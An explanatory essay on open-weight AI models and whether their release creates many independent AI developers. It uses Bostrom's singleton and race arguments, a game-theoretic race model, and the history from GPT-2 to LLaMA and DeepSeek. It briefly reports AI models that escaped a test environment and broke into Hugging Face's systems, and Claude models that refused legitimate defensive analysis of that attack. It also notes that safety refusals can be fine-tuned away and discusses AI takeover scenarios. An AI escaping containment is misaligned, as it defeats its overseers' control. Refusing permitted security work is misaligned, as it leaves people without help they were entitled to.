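# Open-weight AI releases and the number of actors with near-frontier AI

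## What open weights are, and what would make AI development multipolar

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, anyone can download. Whoever has the weights and enough hardware can run the model without its developer's help or permission, and can change it. Users of the best-known AI systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, instead send their requests to computers that the company controls and never hold the model. Several developers have published the weights of highly capable models, from Meta's Llama in 2023 to Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in 2026. These developers include Meta in the United States, Mistral in France, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in China. Their releases raise the question of whether free copies of very capable models create many independent centres of AI development or only many users of what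 a few centres make.

### What a download contains

A language model converts an input, such as a question, into a list of numbers, then multiplies and adds these numbers through many layers to produce a score for each possible next fragment of text. The weights are the multipliers. Training starts from more or less random weights and adjusts them using examples, which for a large language model run to trillions of word fragments, according to a 2024 report by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency. Using the weights also requires the architecture (the plan of the layers) and the code that runs the model. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, counts both as parts of a model too, and they usually come with the download.

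Someone who has all that can run the model on a local machine or rented cloud computers without sending data back to the developer. NTIA also lists several ways to alter the model. Fine-tuning continues the training on new examples, for instance in a language that was scarce in the original data. Quantisation stores each weight less precisely, so the model needs less memory. Pruning removes some weights, and merging combines several models into one. All of this typically takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch, and NTIA expected the difference to grow.

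Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, says that a small number of harmful examples is enough to do this.

Downloading an open-weight model does not provide the means to make it. Most developers of these models keep their training data and training code private, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that outsiders cannot reproduce a model without them. Even if developers disclosed everything, anyone reproducing a leading model would still have to pay for the work. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad survey of the research on AI risks.

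This is also why "open-weight" and "open-source" mean different things, although news reports often use them interchangeably. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, an open-source model has to come with the code that produced its weights and with information about the training data. Meta's Llama models don't meet this definition because they have a restrictive licence and come with code for running the model but not for training it.

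At the other end are closed models, which outsiders can reach only through the developer's app or programming interface (API), if at all. Some closed developers let customers fine-tune a model on the company's own machines, which makes the line between closed and open less sharp. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example. These customers can adapt a model much as someone who downloads one can, but only for as long as the developer allows it.

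A developer of a closed model can cut off a customer, retire the model or fix a fault for everyone at once, but it can do none of these after releasing the weights. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but anyone who kept the files can pass them on. In December 2023, Mistral gave up even that control by publishing the weights of its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that works without a central host. Tse and colleagues call release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model at any time but nobody can close it again.

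Licences are a weak substitute for control. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese users used Meta's models for military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited. However, NTIA notes that large and heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, where legal orders can be enforced. A government might therefore still make published weights harder to use at scale, even though they cannot be recalled, and this matters more as models grow.

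### One pole or several

Much of the debate about who will hold power over advanced AI uses terms from philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. An outcome is unipolar if one actor controls the most capable AI and can prevail over all others, and multipolar if several independent actors have comparable AI and none can dominate the rest.

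Which of these comes about depends largely on whether anyone gains what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. An ordinary lead is not enough, and the size of the lead needed depends on the rivals. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not do so today. Openness could matter partly because, if it strengthens the followers, the leader needs a larger advantage to dominate.

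In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book, readers applied the concept of a decisive advantage to a historical case. One proposed the United States in 1945, which had a few atomic bombs when nobody else had any and might have used them to subdue the Soviet Union. Another was unconvinced, since the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry. Grace thought the scenario plausible for the United States, which was already a large fraction of the world, but much harder for any small group involved in the project. The exchange shows that a technological monopoly can fall far short of a decisive advantage and that what an actor had before the breakthrough matters a good deal, though it doesn't settle what the United States could have done in 1945.

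An actor with such an advantage could use it to set up a singleton, which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would count as a singleton, but so would a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise stayed out of sight. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form.

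A singleton could also form without one actor taking the lead, so a multipolar outcome may be temporary. A 2020 blog summary of the eleventh chapter of *Superintelligence* gives two routes from a multipolar world to a singleton. The powers might unite by treaty, or a second technological transition might give one of them the advantage that none gained in the first.

*Multipolar Scenarios*, a short encyclopedia entry by Raemon and Dakara on the forum LessWrong, defines a multipolar scenario more loosely, as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. A world in which one company was far ahead of everyone else, but could not or would not take over, would be multipolar under this definition but not under the stricter one, which requires several independent actors with comparable AI. The stricter definition is the relevant one for open releases, since the usual claim for them is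 that they spread power, not merely that they prevent a takeover.

### Who counts as a capable actor

The frontier is the highest capability among publicly known models at a given date, and a near-frontier model is within about a year of it on some stated measure. The number of actors with near-frontier AI depends on what an actor must be able to do to count as having it.

An operator can run a given model on hardware it controls. Hugging Face, the company behind the hosting site, was an operator in July 2026, after OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment broke into its systems. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reports that the company first asked Anthropic's Claude models to help analyse the attack, but they refused much of the work because it resembled hacking. The company then used a version of Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 that Nvidia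 had quantised, and got useful results.

An adapter can also retrain a downloaded model for its own purposes. NTIA cites Taiwan LLM, a language model that Lin and Chen fitted to Taiwan's language and culture in 2023. An independent developer can go further than either by training the next model of comparable rank without anyone else's weights. Z.ai, for example, followed GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3.

The Hugging Face episode shows how much the number of capable actors depends on what is counted. Z.ai trained the model, Nvidia compressed it and Hugging Face ran it. Counting every company that held the weights gives three capable actors, but only one company, Z.ai, produced the capability through its training.

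The numbers differ much more across the whole field. Özcan and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in mid-2025. Most were nowhere near the frontier (even among the ten most downloaded, some were about 400 times larger than others), and one person can upload many. Still, the figure gives some idea of how many adapters there might be. Brookings, by contrast, names just seven startups in the open-weight business across the United States, China and France, including Hugging Face.

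Tse and colleagues sort actors differently, into four tiers by what they can do to a set of weights: ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced actors comparable to a developer. They use the tiers to judge misuse, where actors in one tier can pass abilities to those in another. A professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result, which an ordinary user can then run with no special skill. Abilities that an adapter adds to a model spread in the same way, but the ability to train a successor does not, because no file contains it.

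Some developers train their own weights but use distillation, which means training on the outputs of another developer's stronger model. They count as independent because they don't need anyone else's weights, but it is hard to tell from outside whether they would keep their rank if the stronger model became unavailable.

### The argument in four premises

Supporters of open release often say that it spreads power. Brookings warns of an "overconcentration of power" if a handful of closed providers come to dominate American AI. Tse and colleagues count among the benefits of open weights that they distribute the capacity to "develop, evaluate, govern, and benefit from AI". Neither source is neutral: the Brookings piece is a work of advocacy, and Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework, makes its name with open models. The phrase in the framework also runs together things that the three kinds of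 actor pull apart, since an actor can benefit from a model, and evaluate it, with no prospect of developing the next one. Spelled out in full, the argument that open releases lead to a multipolar outcome needs four premises:

1. Releases put near-frontier models in many hands.
2. Holding such a model gives an actor real independent capability.
3. Releases continue as models approach superintelligence.
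4. No actor gains a decisive lead first.

If any of them is false, the argument fails, but the outcome could still be multipolar. Several closed developers could keep pace with one another even if nobody else had useful weights. The question is how much open releases contribute to multipolarity.

The main evidence for the claim that open weights put near-frontier AI in many hands is the lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and the first open-weight model matching it. Published estimates differ. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts the lag at "only several months", while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives just under a year in one place and about a year in another. Hardware also matters, because an actor gains no power from weights it cannot run.

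Whether having a model's weights amounts to independent capability depends partly on what recipients go on to do. The premise would be stronger if companies that began with someone else's weights later trained comparable models of their own, and weaker if they kept waiting for the next release. Training costs also matter. NTIA quotes an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the cost of training leading models doubles roughly every ten months. At that pace, the cost of becoming an independent developer of such models would rise more than fivefold in two years.

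Whether developers keep releasing open weights depends on their motives and on government rules, both of which can change as models become more capable. Z.ai has already moved some way from publishing weights immediately. Citing dual-use risks, it let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then opened wider access, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Staged release may allow developers to keep publishing weights as models gain dangerous capabilities, or it may be an early step towards withholding them. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, publishing the weights of some models might enable acute misuse, while withholding the weights of others might concentrate a great deal of power.

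The premise about a decisive lead depends above all on how fast capability improves. Suppose that some measure of capability doubles every *T* months and that the best open model trails the leader by *L* months. The leader is then ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*T*). With a lag of eight months and a doubling time of two years, the factor is about 1.26, which is unlikely to be decisive. With the same lag, the factor is 4 if the doubling time falls to four months and 256 if it falls to one month. Real capability does not reduce to one number that doubles on schedule, but the arithmetic shows why a lag that is reassuring in ordinary times may not be in a fast transition.

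*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which better software takes AI to superintelligence within perhaps a year. In *My takeaways from AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2025), who co-wrote the scenario, concludes that open models would trail too far behind in such a transition to act as a check on the leading systems.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano took a calmer view in the discussion under Grace's post. He agreed that a very fast change in capability could give someone a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised the rest of the world. He imagined a company with 0.01% of the world's resources suddenly holding 90% because the value of AI research had shot up. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. On both views, the evidence to watch is the rate of progress and any sign that it is accelerating. But public measurements of that rate can miss a stronger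 model that a company keeps for internal use, and the lag between published models doesn't show how far ahead that model is.

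## From the first arguments for openness to Llama, 2015 to 2024

The hope that wide access would keep anyone from dominating AI predates these models. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested that the technology belong to the world through a nonprofit. *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, published by the newsletter Internal Tech Emails, reproduces the message.

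### OpenAI's case for spreading AI

By December the two men were co-chairs of OpenAI, a new nonprofit laboratory. OpenAI (2015) announced that it would encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. It did not promise to publish its models. Its stated aim was for AI to be an extension of individual human wills and to reach people as broadly and evenly as possible. MIT Technology Review, in *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), quoted the sentence stating this aim a day after the launch, with the ending "as is possible safely", but the version on OpenAI's website today omits "safely".

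Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defence against the misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible, because then no single person or small group would have an "AI superpower".

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, disagreed. On 2 January 2016 he wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI would not magically solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. He linked to *Should AI Be Open?*, a post by Scott Alexander. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that if AI suddenly jumped from modest to overwhelming capability (a hard takeoff), and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enormous amounts of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that it would "make sense to start being less open" as AI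 came closer. The "open" in the company's name, he wrote, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup". The exchange became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, and Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces it in full.

Sutskever added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and perhaps the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI (2024) quoted the email to show that Musk had never expected it to open-source its most advanced AI, but the quotation in the body of its post stopped just before that remark. The remark suggests that OpenAI was open in its early years at least partly to recruit researchers, who like to publish. A company that is open for that reason has less reason to stay open once it can attract researchers with money. The court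 never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission, because in May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed his claims (Los Angeles Times, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*, 2026).

Sutskever's reading of "open" also separates two goals that Musk's defence had joined: spreading the benefits of AI and keeping a small group from holding the superpower. A company can spread the benefits to hundreds of millions of people by selling cheap access to a closed model, but if it remains the only holder of the weights, it can still become that small group.

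### Why openness tightens a race

The AI safety community was also divided. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, wrote that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create human-level AI in a few hands. She also pointed to a paper by Bostrom, already circulating at the time, that stated the opposite worry most fully.

Bostrom (2017) argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that if all developers have the same algorithms, or even the same source code, they differ mainly in computing power and data. More actors can then work near the state of the art, and the leader's margin shrinks.

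A developer with only a small lead can't pause without losing it. Bostrom supposes that a developer needs six more months, after its AI is otherwise finished, to build and test the means of controlling it. A developer with a two-year lead could take the six months and still finish first, but in a close race someone less careful would overtake it. The same applies to any safety measure that makes an AI less effective. If the safe version ran a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, only a developer far ahead of its rivals could use it and still finish first.

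The number of competitors matters regardless of the margin, because it takes only one of them to go ahead without safeguards. Suppose each developer independently has a 5% chance of being willing to do so. The chance that at least one is willing is then about 14% with three developers and about 79% with thirty. Real developers influence one another, so the chances are not independent, but Bostrom also expects a larger group to find it harder to agree on restraint.

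Openness makes a singleton less likely for much the same reason. Nobody gets far enough ahead to impose one, and creating one by agreement requires the consent of more parties. Bostrom distinguishes this from an effect he finds attractive, that openness makes it harder for a small group to capture the future. Someone could reasonably oppose a takeover by a small group and still want a singleton, because some dangers are hard to manage without one. His example is an engineered microorganism that is cheap to make, can devastate the natural environment, and is too expensive to defend against. If many independent actors can make it, one eventually will, whether by accident, for blackmail or in war. He also worries that competing owners of digital minds would keep copying them until each could barely earn its running costs, and that no country could stop this alone. On balance, he judges that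 openness about code and science worsens existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

Bostrom was unconvinced that many AIs could keep each other in check. The existence of many competing humans, he noted, did little for the other hominid species that once shared the planet with *Homo sapiens*. He also argued that openness might make AIs more alike, since developers who build on the same code may reproduce the same flaw. The second objection is even stronger for open weights, because everyone who adapts a downloaded model starts from the same training, including whatever went wrong in it.

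He was less sure who would gain from openness. Equal access to algorithms favours governments and large companies if hardware is the bottleneck, because they can buy more of it, but openness favours small groups if the bottleneck is one last clever idea. When development is closed, a team has to make every discovery itself, so doubling its size more than doubles its chance of winning. When everyone shares the same ideas and the winner only has to add the last one, a team's chance is roughly proportional to its size.

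None of this made openness a mistake in 2017. Anything a laboratory published then would probably have spread anyway by the time it mattered, so a project might start open, collect the benefits and close later, much as Sutskever had proposed. But Bostrom argued that if a developer can stop being open at the critical moment, its openness now does not commit it to sharing advanced AI. This weakens one of the main reasons for openness, the hope of preventing a monopoly.

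Bostrom was writing about code and ideas, however, and published weights have a different effect. Publishing a better training method narrows the gap in what actors can build next, although each actor still has to pay for its own training. Downloaded weights give an actor the finished result of another developer's training but usually not the means to repeat it, so publishing them mostly narrows the gap in what actors can use now. It brings competitors closer in building the next system only to the extent that having the current one helps them build it.

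### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already put the central worry into a small mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

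A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The remaining variable, µ, sets how much capability matters compared with corner-cutting. Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score, which can make up any gap in capability if µ is 1 but rarely changes the winner if µ is 10.

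Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. Take the case in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, several things follow:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ.
- Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to a rival, because either AI works with probability *s*, and a working AI is worth 1 to the team if it is its own and 1 − *e* if it is not. The gain is therefore ε*se*/µ.
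- In the 1/*n* of cases that it would have won anyway, it adds ε to the chance of disaster. This costs it ε/*n*.

Gain and cost balance when *s* = µ/(*en*). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(*en*), which falls to zero when µ reaches *en*. More teams, more enmity and a smaller role for capability all raise the risk.

The answer changes if teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability takes more precautions the stronger it is. If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap between the best two teams counts, and the leader is as careful as that gap allows. With enmity at its maximum of 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

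| What teams know | 2 teams, µ = 1 | 5 teams, µ = 1 | 2 teams, µ = 10 | 5 teams, µ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 22% |

Adding teams raises the risk everywhere except in the middle row at µ = 10. There, only weak teams cut corners, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. In the bottom row, extra teams raise the risk because the runner-up is usually closer to the leader with five teams than with two.

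The more surprising result is that teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capabilities, as a comparison of the top row with the others shows. Knowing how capable a team is differs from having access to its technology. A closed developer that publishes its test scores gives rivals that knowledge without the technology. Releasing weights gives them both, since any rival can then test the model.

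Openness affects the other variables too. It may lower µ by making teams more alike. It may also lower *e*, the enmity between teams, and Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to build trust. Suppose that µ is 1, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and openness turns two bitter rivals into five teams with half the enmity. The risk rises from 50% to 60%. If enmity had stayed the same, it would have risen to 80%. So how much more dangerous openness makes the race depends partly on how much goodwill it creates, which nobody has measured.

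The effect on *n* is easy to overstate, because *n* counts only teams that could build the first powerful AI. Someone who only runs or fine-tunes a downloaded model is not such a team, so a release with a million downloads might not change *n*. The race model also leaves out anything these people might do with their copies, good or bad. It does support the claim that if open releases create more independent developers, they probably make the race more dangerous as well as more multipolar.

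### From GPT-2 to the LLaMA leak

In 2019, OpenAI developed GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It released the model in stages because it worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and automated spam. A version with 124 million parameters (another word for weights) came out in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). Each delay gave OpenAI and its partners time to look for misuse of the smaller models before the next release.

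Other groups could replicate GPT-2 themselves, though. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, meant to publish his replication but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Students at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer workable because motivated actors could reproduce the results.

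When OpenAI released the last version of GPT-2, it reported no strong evidence of misuse, although researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. The lack of evidence is weak reassurance, because OpenAI mostly monitored public forums and admitted that it could not see everything. It is also hard to say what the nine-month delay achieved, because the feared wave of misuse did not follow. The episode does show that a delay lasts only while everyone else either chooses not to publish a similar model or can't afford to train one.

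OpenAI then became less open, as Sutskever had said it should. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through an API, and its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 did not disclose the model's size. Other developers had less success controlling access. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but somebody leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

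The same thing happened to Meta a few months later. In February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters (*Runaway LLaMA*), and invited researchers to apply for access. On 3 March, about a week after applications opened, someone posted the models on the message board 4chan as a BitTorrent download (Computing, *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*). A day later one user announced that he had the smallest model running in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory (gHacks, *Brace for impact*), which a single high-end gaming card has.

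LLaMA was unusually well suited to this. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues at Meta had trained fairly small models on a lot of text, which made training more expensive but the finished models cheaper to run. They reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, despite having less than a tenth as many parameters.

In June, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the company seemed to have done minimal vetting and that anyone in the world could now use the model without oversight (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). But Meta had already said it would not give up its open approach to research, as Fortune (2023) reported in the week of the leak.

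### Why Meta gave its models away

Meta followed the leak with a larger and deliberate release. From July 2023, almost anyone who accepted the licence could download Llama 2 and use it commercially. The licence required companies whose products already had more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission, and it barred everyone from using the model's outputs to improve a competing language model.

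A year later came Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion word fragments. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per fragment, so the total was:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

By the same rule, training the largest LLaMA model of 2023 on 1.4 trillion tokens had taken about 5.5 × 10^23 operations. Meta had increased its training compute about seventyfold in 17 months, and it released the new model's weights.

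Zuckerberg explained why in an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. One reason was that open models would ensure "that power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies", a passage LWN quotes in *Zuckerberg: Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Another was national security. He wrote that models fit on a thumb drive and America's adversaries are good at espionage, so in a world of closed models the adversaries would have the best ones anyway while startups, universities and small businesses went without. The website AI for Less Suffering reproduces this part of the letter. (At two bytes per weight, the largest Llama 3.1 takes up about 810 gigabytes, which would fit only on a large thumb drive.) The argument holds only if developers cannot protect their weights much better than they did in 2024. It also does not apply to adversaries who are poor at espionage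 and could get the weights only if they were public.

The business reasons are better evidence of how long such releases might last. In the passage quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler, Zuckerberg said he wanted Meta always to have access to the best technology without being locked into a competitor's. Meta's apps run on phones whose software Apple controls, and Entrepreneur reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’* that he blamed Apple's restrictions for much of his interest in open AI.

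Releasing Llama also cost Meta little revenue. If OpenAI published the weights of its best model, other companies could run it and undercut OpenAI's API. Meta earned its money from advertising in its apps, and Zuckerberg said that selling access to models "isn't our business model". Seven years earlier, Bostrom had described how a firm can profit from an idea it gives away if it owns something the idea makes more valuable, as when a software company gives away a program and sells technical support. Meta's apps were such an asset. If outsiders adopted Llama, they would also write tools for it and find cheaper ways to run it, which Meta could then use.

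The 700-million-user clause fits this account rather well, because it let small firms build on Llama for free while keeping Meta's largest rivals from doing so without its consent. None of these reasons obliged Meta to publish future models. If it began to sell access, or had a model so good that keeping it private was worth more than outside help, the same reasoning would favor withholding the weights. Meta later turned to closed models, though by August 2026 it was planning to publish weights again, according to Fortune (2026).

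### How one release creates further actors

The immediate effect of a release is to create operators. It can create adapters and help independent developers too, by several routes.

Quantisation shrinks a model by rounding its weights so that each takes up fewer bits, with some loss of quality. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, but only 3.5 at four bits, or half a byte. Within days of the LLaMA leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that ran such compressed models on an ordinary laptop. This works less well for the largest models. The 405-billion-parameter Llama still needs about 200 gigabytes of memory at four bits per weight, far more than an ordinary laptop has.

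Post-training turns an operator into an adapter. The original LLaMA models had learned only to continue text, so they were awkward to use as assistants. In March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford showed in *Alpaca* how cheaply one could change that:

1. They started from 175 instructions with answers, all written by people.
2. They gave these as examples to one of OpenAI's closed models, text-davinci-003, and had it write more of the same kind. This produced 52,000 instructions with answers and cost less than $500.
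3. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the 52,000 examples. This took three hours on eight of Nvidia's A100 chips and cost less than $100.

In a blind comparison, Alpaca's developers at Stanford preferred its answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. Their fine-tuning took 24 chip-hours. Meta had used about 82,000 hours on the same type of chip, more than three thousand times as many, to train the model they started from.

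Adapting a model can take fewer than 24 chip-hours. Low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft proposed in 2021, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. Some layers in the smallest LLaMA contain square tables of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million numbers each. For each table it adapts, the technique trains two narrow tables, one of 4,096 by 8 and one of 8 by 4,096, and adds their product to the original. The narrow tables contain 65,536 numbers in total, about 0.4% as many as the full table. Hobbyists soon used the technique to repeat the Alpaca experiment on a single gaming card.

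Alpaca was also a case of distillation, since its training examples came from a stronger model. The Stanford team therefore depended on Meta for the weights and on OpenAI for the examples. OpenAI's terms forbade using its outputs to develop competing models, which was one reason the team restricted Alpaca to academic research. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, by contrast, allowed developers to train other models on the model's outputs, as long as the name of any such model they distributed began with "Llama".

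Training on a stronger model's outputs may transfer less capability than it appears to. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained a range of open models on ChatGPT's outputs. Human raters at first found the results about as good as ChatGPT, but more targeted tests showed that the models had picked up its confident style and had hardly caught up on tasks their training examples did not cover. The researchers concluded that a better base model would help more than better imitation. Their findings also cast doubt on Alpaca's near tie, which its own developers judged, using mostly the kind of questions it had been trained on. Someone adapting a model can make it much more useful for $600, but most of its knowledge still comes from the original training, which someone else paid for.

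Copying the architecture is the route most relevant to independent development. A new developer takes the published design, starts from random weights and trains the model itself. This saves the time needed to find a working design, and the model works immediately with all the tools others have written for Llama. The developer still needs as many chips and as much data, and it has to know how to manage a large training run.

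Early Chinese models reused either LLaMA's weights or only its architecture. Cui, Yang and Yao, in *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca* (2023), started with the weights. They added 20,000 Chinese entries to LLaMA's vocabulary, which had few Chinese characters and so broke Chinese text into inefficiently many pieces. They then trained the model further on Chinese text and fine-tuned it to follow instructions. The Beijing company Baichuan used only the architecture, training its own 7-billion-parameter model in 2023. 01.AI, founded by the computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee, did the same with its 34-billion-parameter model Yi. In November 2023 an outside developer pointed out that Yi had the same architecture as Llama except for the names of two components, and 01.AI agreed to restore the usual names. The company had trained Yi's weights itself on about three trillion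 word fragments, though some people took the matching architecture to mean that it had merely relabelled an American model.

By the definitions used here, Cui and colleagues were adapters, and 01.AI was an independent developer that had used a foreign design. The distinction matters for judging how much Chinese AI depended on Meta. If Meta had stopped publishing at the end of 2023, Cui and colleagues would have had no newer Llama to adapt, while 01.AI could have kept using the design it already had.

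New developers also emerged in these years without building on Llama. In the United Arab Emirates, the state-funded Technology Innovation Institute trained its own Falcon models, releasing one with 40 billion parameters in May 2023 and one with 180 billion in September. The French company Mistral released its first model that same month. It had 7 billion parameters and beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on every benchmark that Mistral reported. Mistral also trained its own weights, but two of its three founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, had co-written Meta's LLaMA paper. They brought experience of training such models, which downloading weights does not provide. The founders also raised €105 million within weeks of starting the company. These entrants suggest that money, chips and experienced people can create an independent developer without anyone else's weights. It is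 less clear that having the weights would be enough without those resources.

### What researchers and the US government recommended

As Llama and its descendants spread, the question of whether to limit such releases became urgent. In September 2023, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, accepted that openness had done far more good than harm in most software. But they argued that some models likely to arrive soon would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They wanted developers to base each decision on a rigorous risk assessment and governments to oversee releases where the stakes were high enough. They also looked for other ways to get the benefits of openness. A developer could release a model in stages, as OpenAI had with GPT-2, or give outside researchers special access to a closed one. It could also spread profit and power by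 sharing its revenue or giving the public a say in its decisions.

That last proposal, to share revenue, addresses Zuckerberg's argument about concentrated power only if the developer keeps its promise. People who hold the weights don't have to rely on the developer's good intentions.

The US government reached a more permissive conclusion. In a July 2024 report, NTIA advised against restricting the publication of weights for the time being. It had assessed marginal risk, meaning the danger that open weights add to that already posed by closed models, search engines and other existing tools. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence about the risks, compare it with thresholds set in advance and be ready to act, possibly by restricting access to some models.

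These recommendations rest on different assumptions about how far open models trailed. Seger and colleagues' case does not depend on the size of the lag. A model that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous to publish even if it is a year behind the best, unless defences have improved in the meantime. A long lag gives people more time to prepare those defences, but the case for assessing each model before release remains.

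NTIA's policy of watching and waiting depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. If dangerous abilities appear in closed models well before open ones, the government can test the closed models and decide what to do. A lag of a year might be long enough. If the lag were a few weeks, or if an open model were the first to acquire a dangerous ability, the weights would probably be public before the government had finished its evaluation.

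## DeepSeek, Qwen and the shift of leading open models to China, 2024 to 2025

When NTIA published its advice in July 2024, Meta had just released Llama 3.1, and the strongest open-weight models were American. In December 2024, the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which put China's best open model ahead of America's on Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of who makes and uses open language models, found that China still led there in January 2026.

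### DeepSeek-V3 and its $5.6 million training run

Liang Wenfeng, who also runs the hedge fund High-Flyer, founded DeepSeek in 2023. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion of them, about one in 18, do any work on a given word fragment. In an ordinary "dense" model such as Llama 3.1, every weight takes part every time. V3 is instead a mixture of experts: most of its layers contain 257 small networks, called experts. One of them processes every fragment, and the layer chooses among the other 256 as follows:

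1. It compares the list of numbers that represents the fragment with a reference list for each expert, which gives each expert a score between 0 and 1.
2. The eight experts with the highest scores process the fragment.
3. The layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score, together with the output of the expert that is always on.

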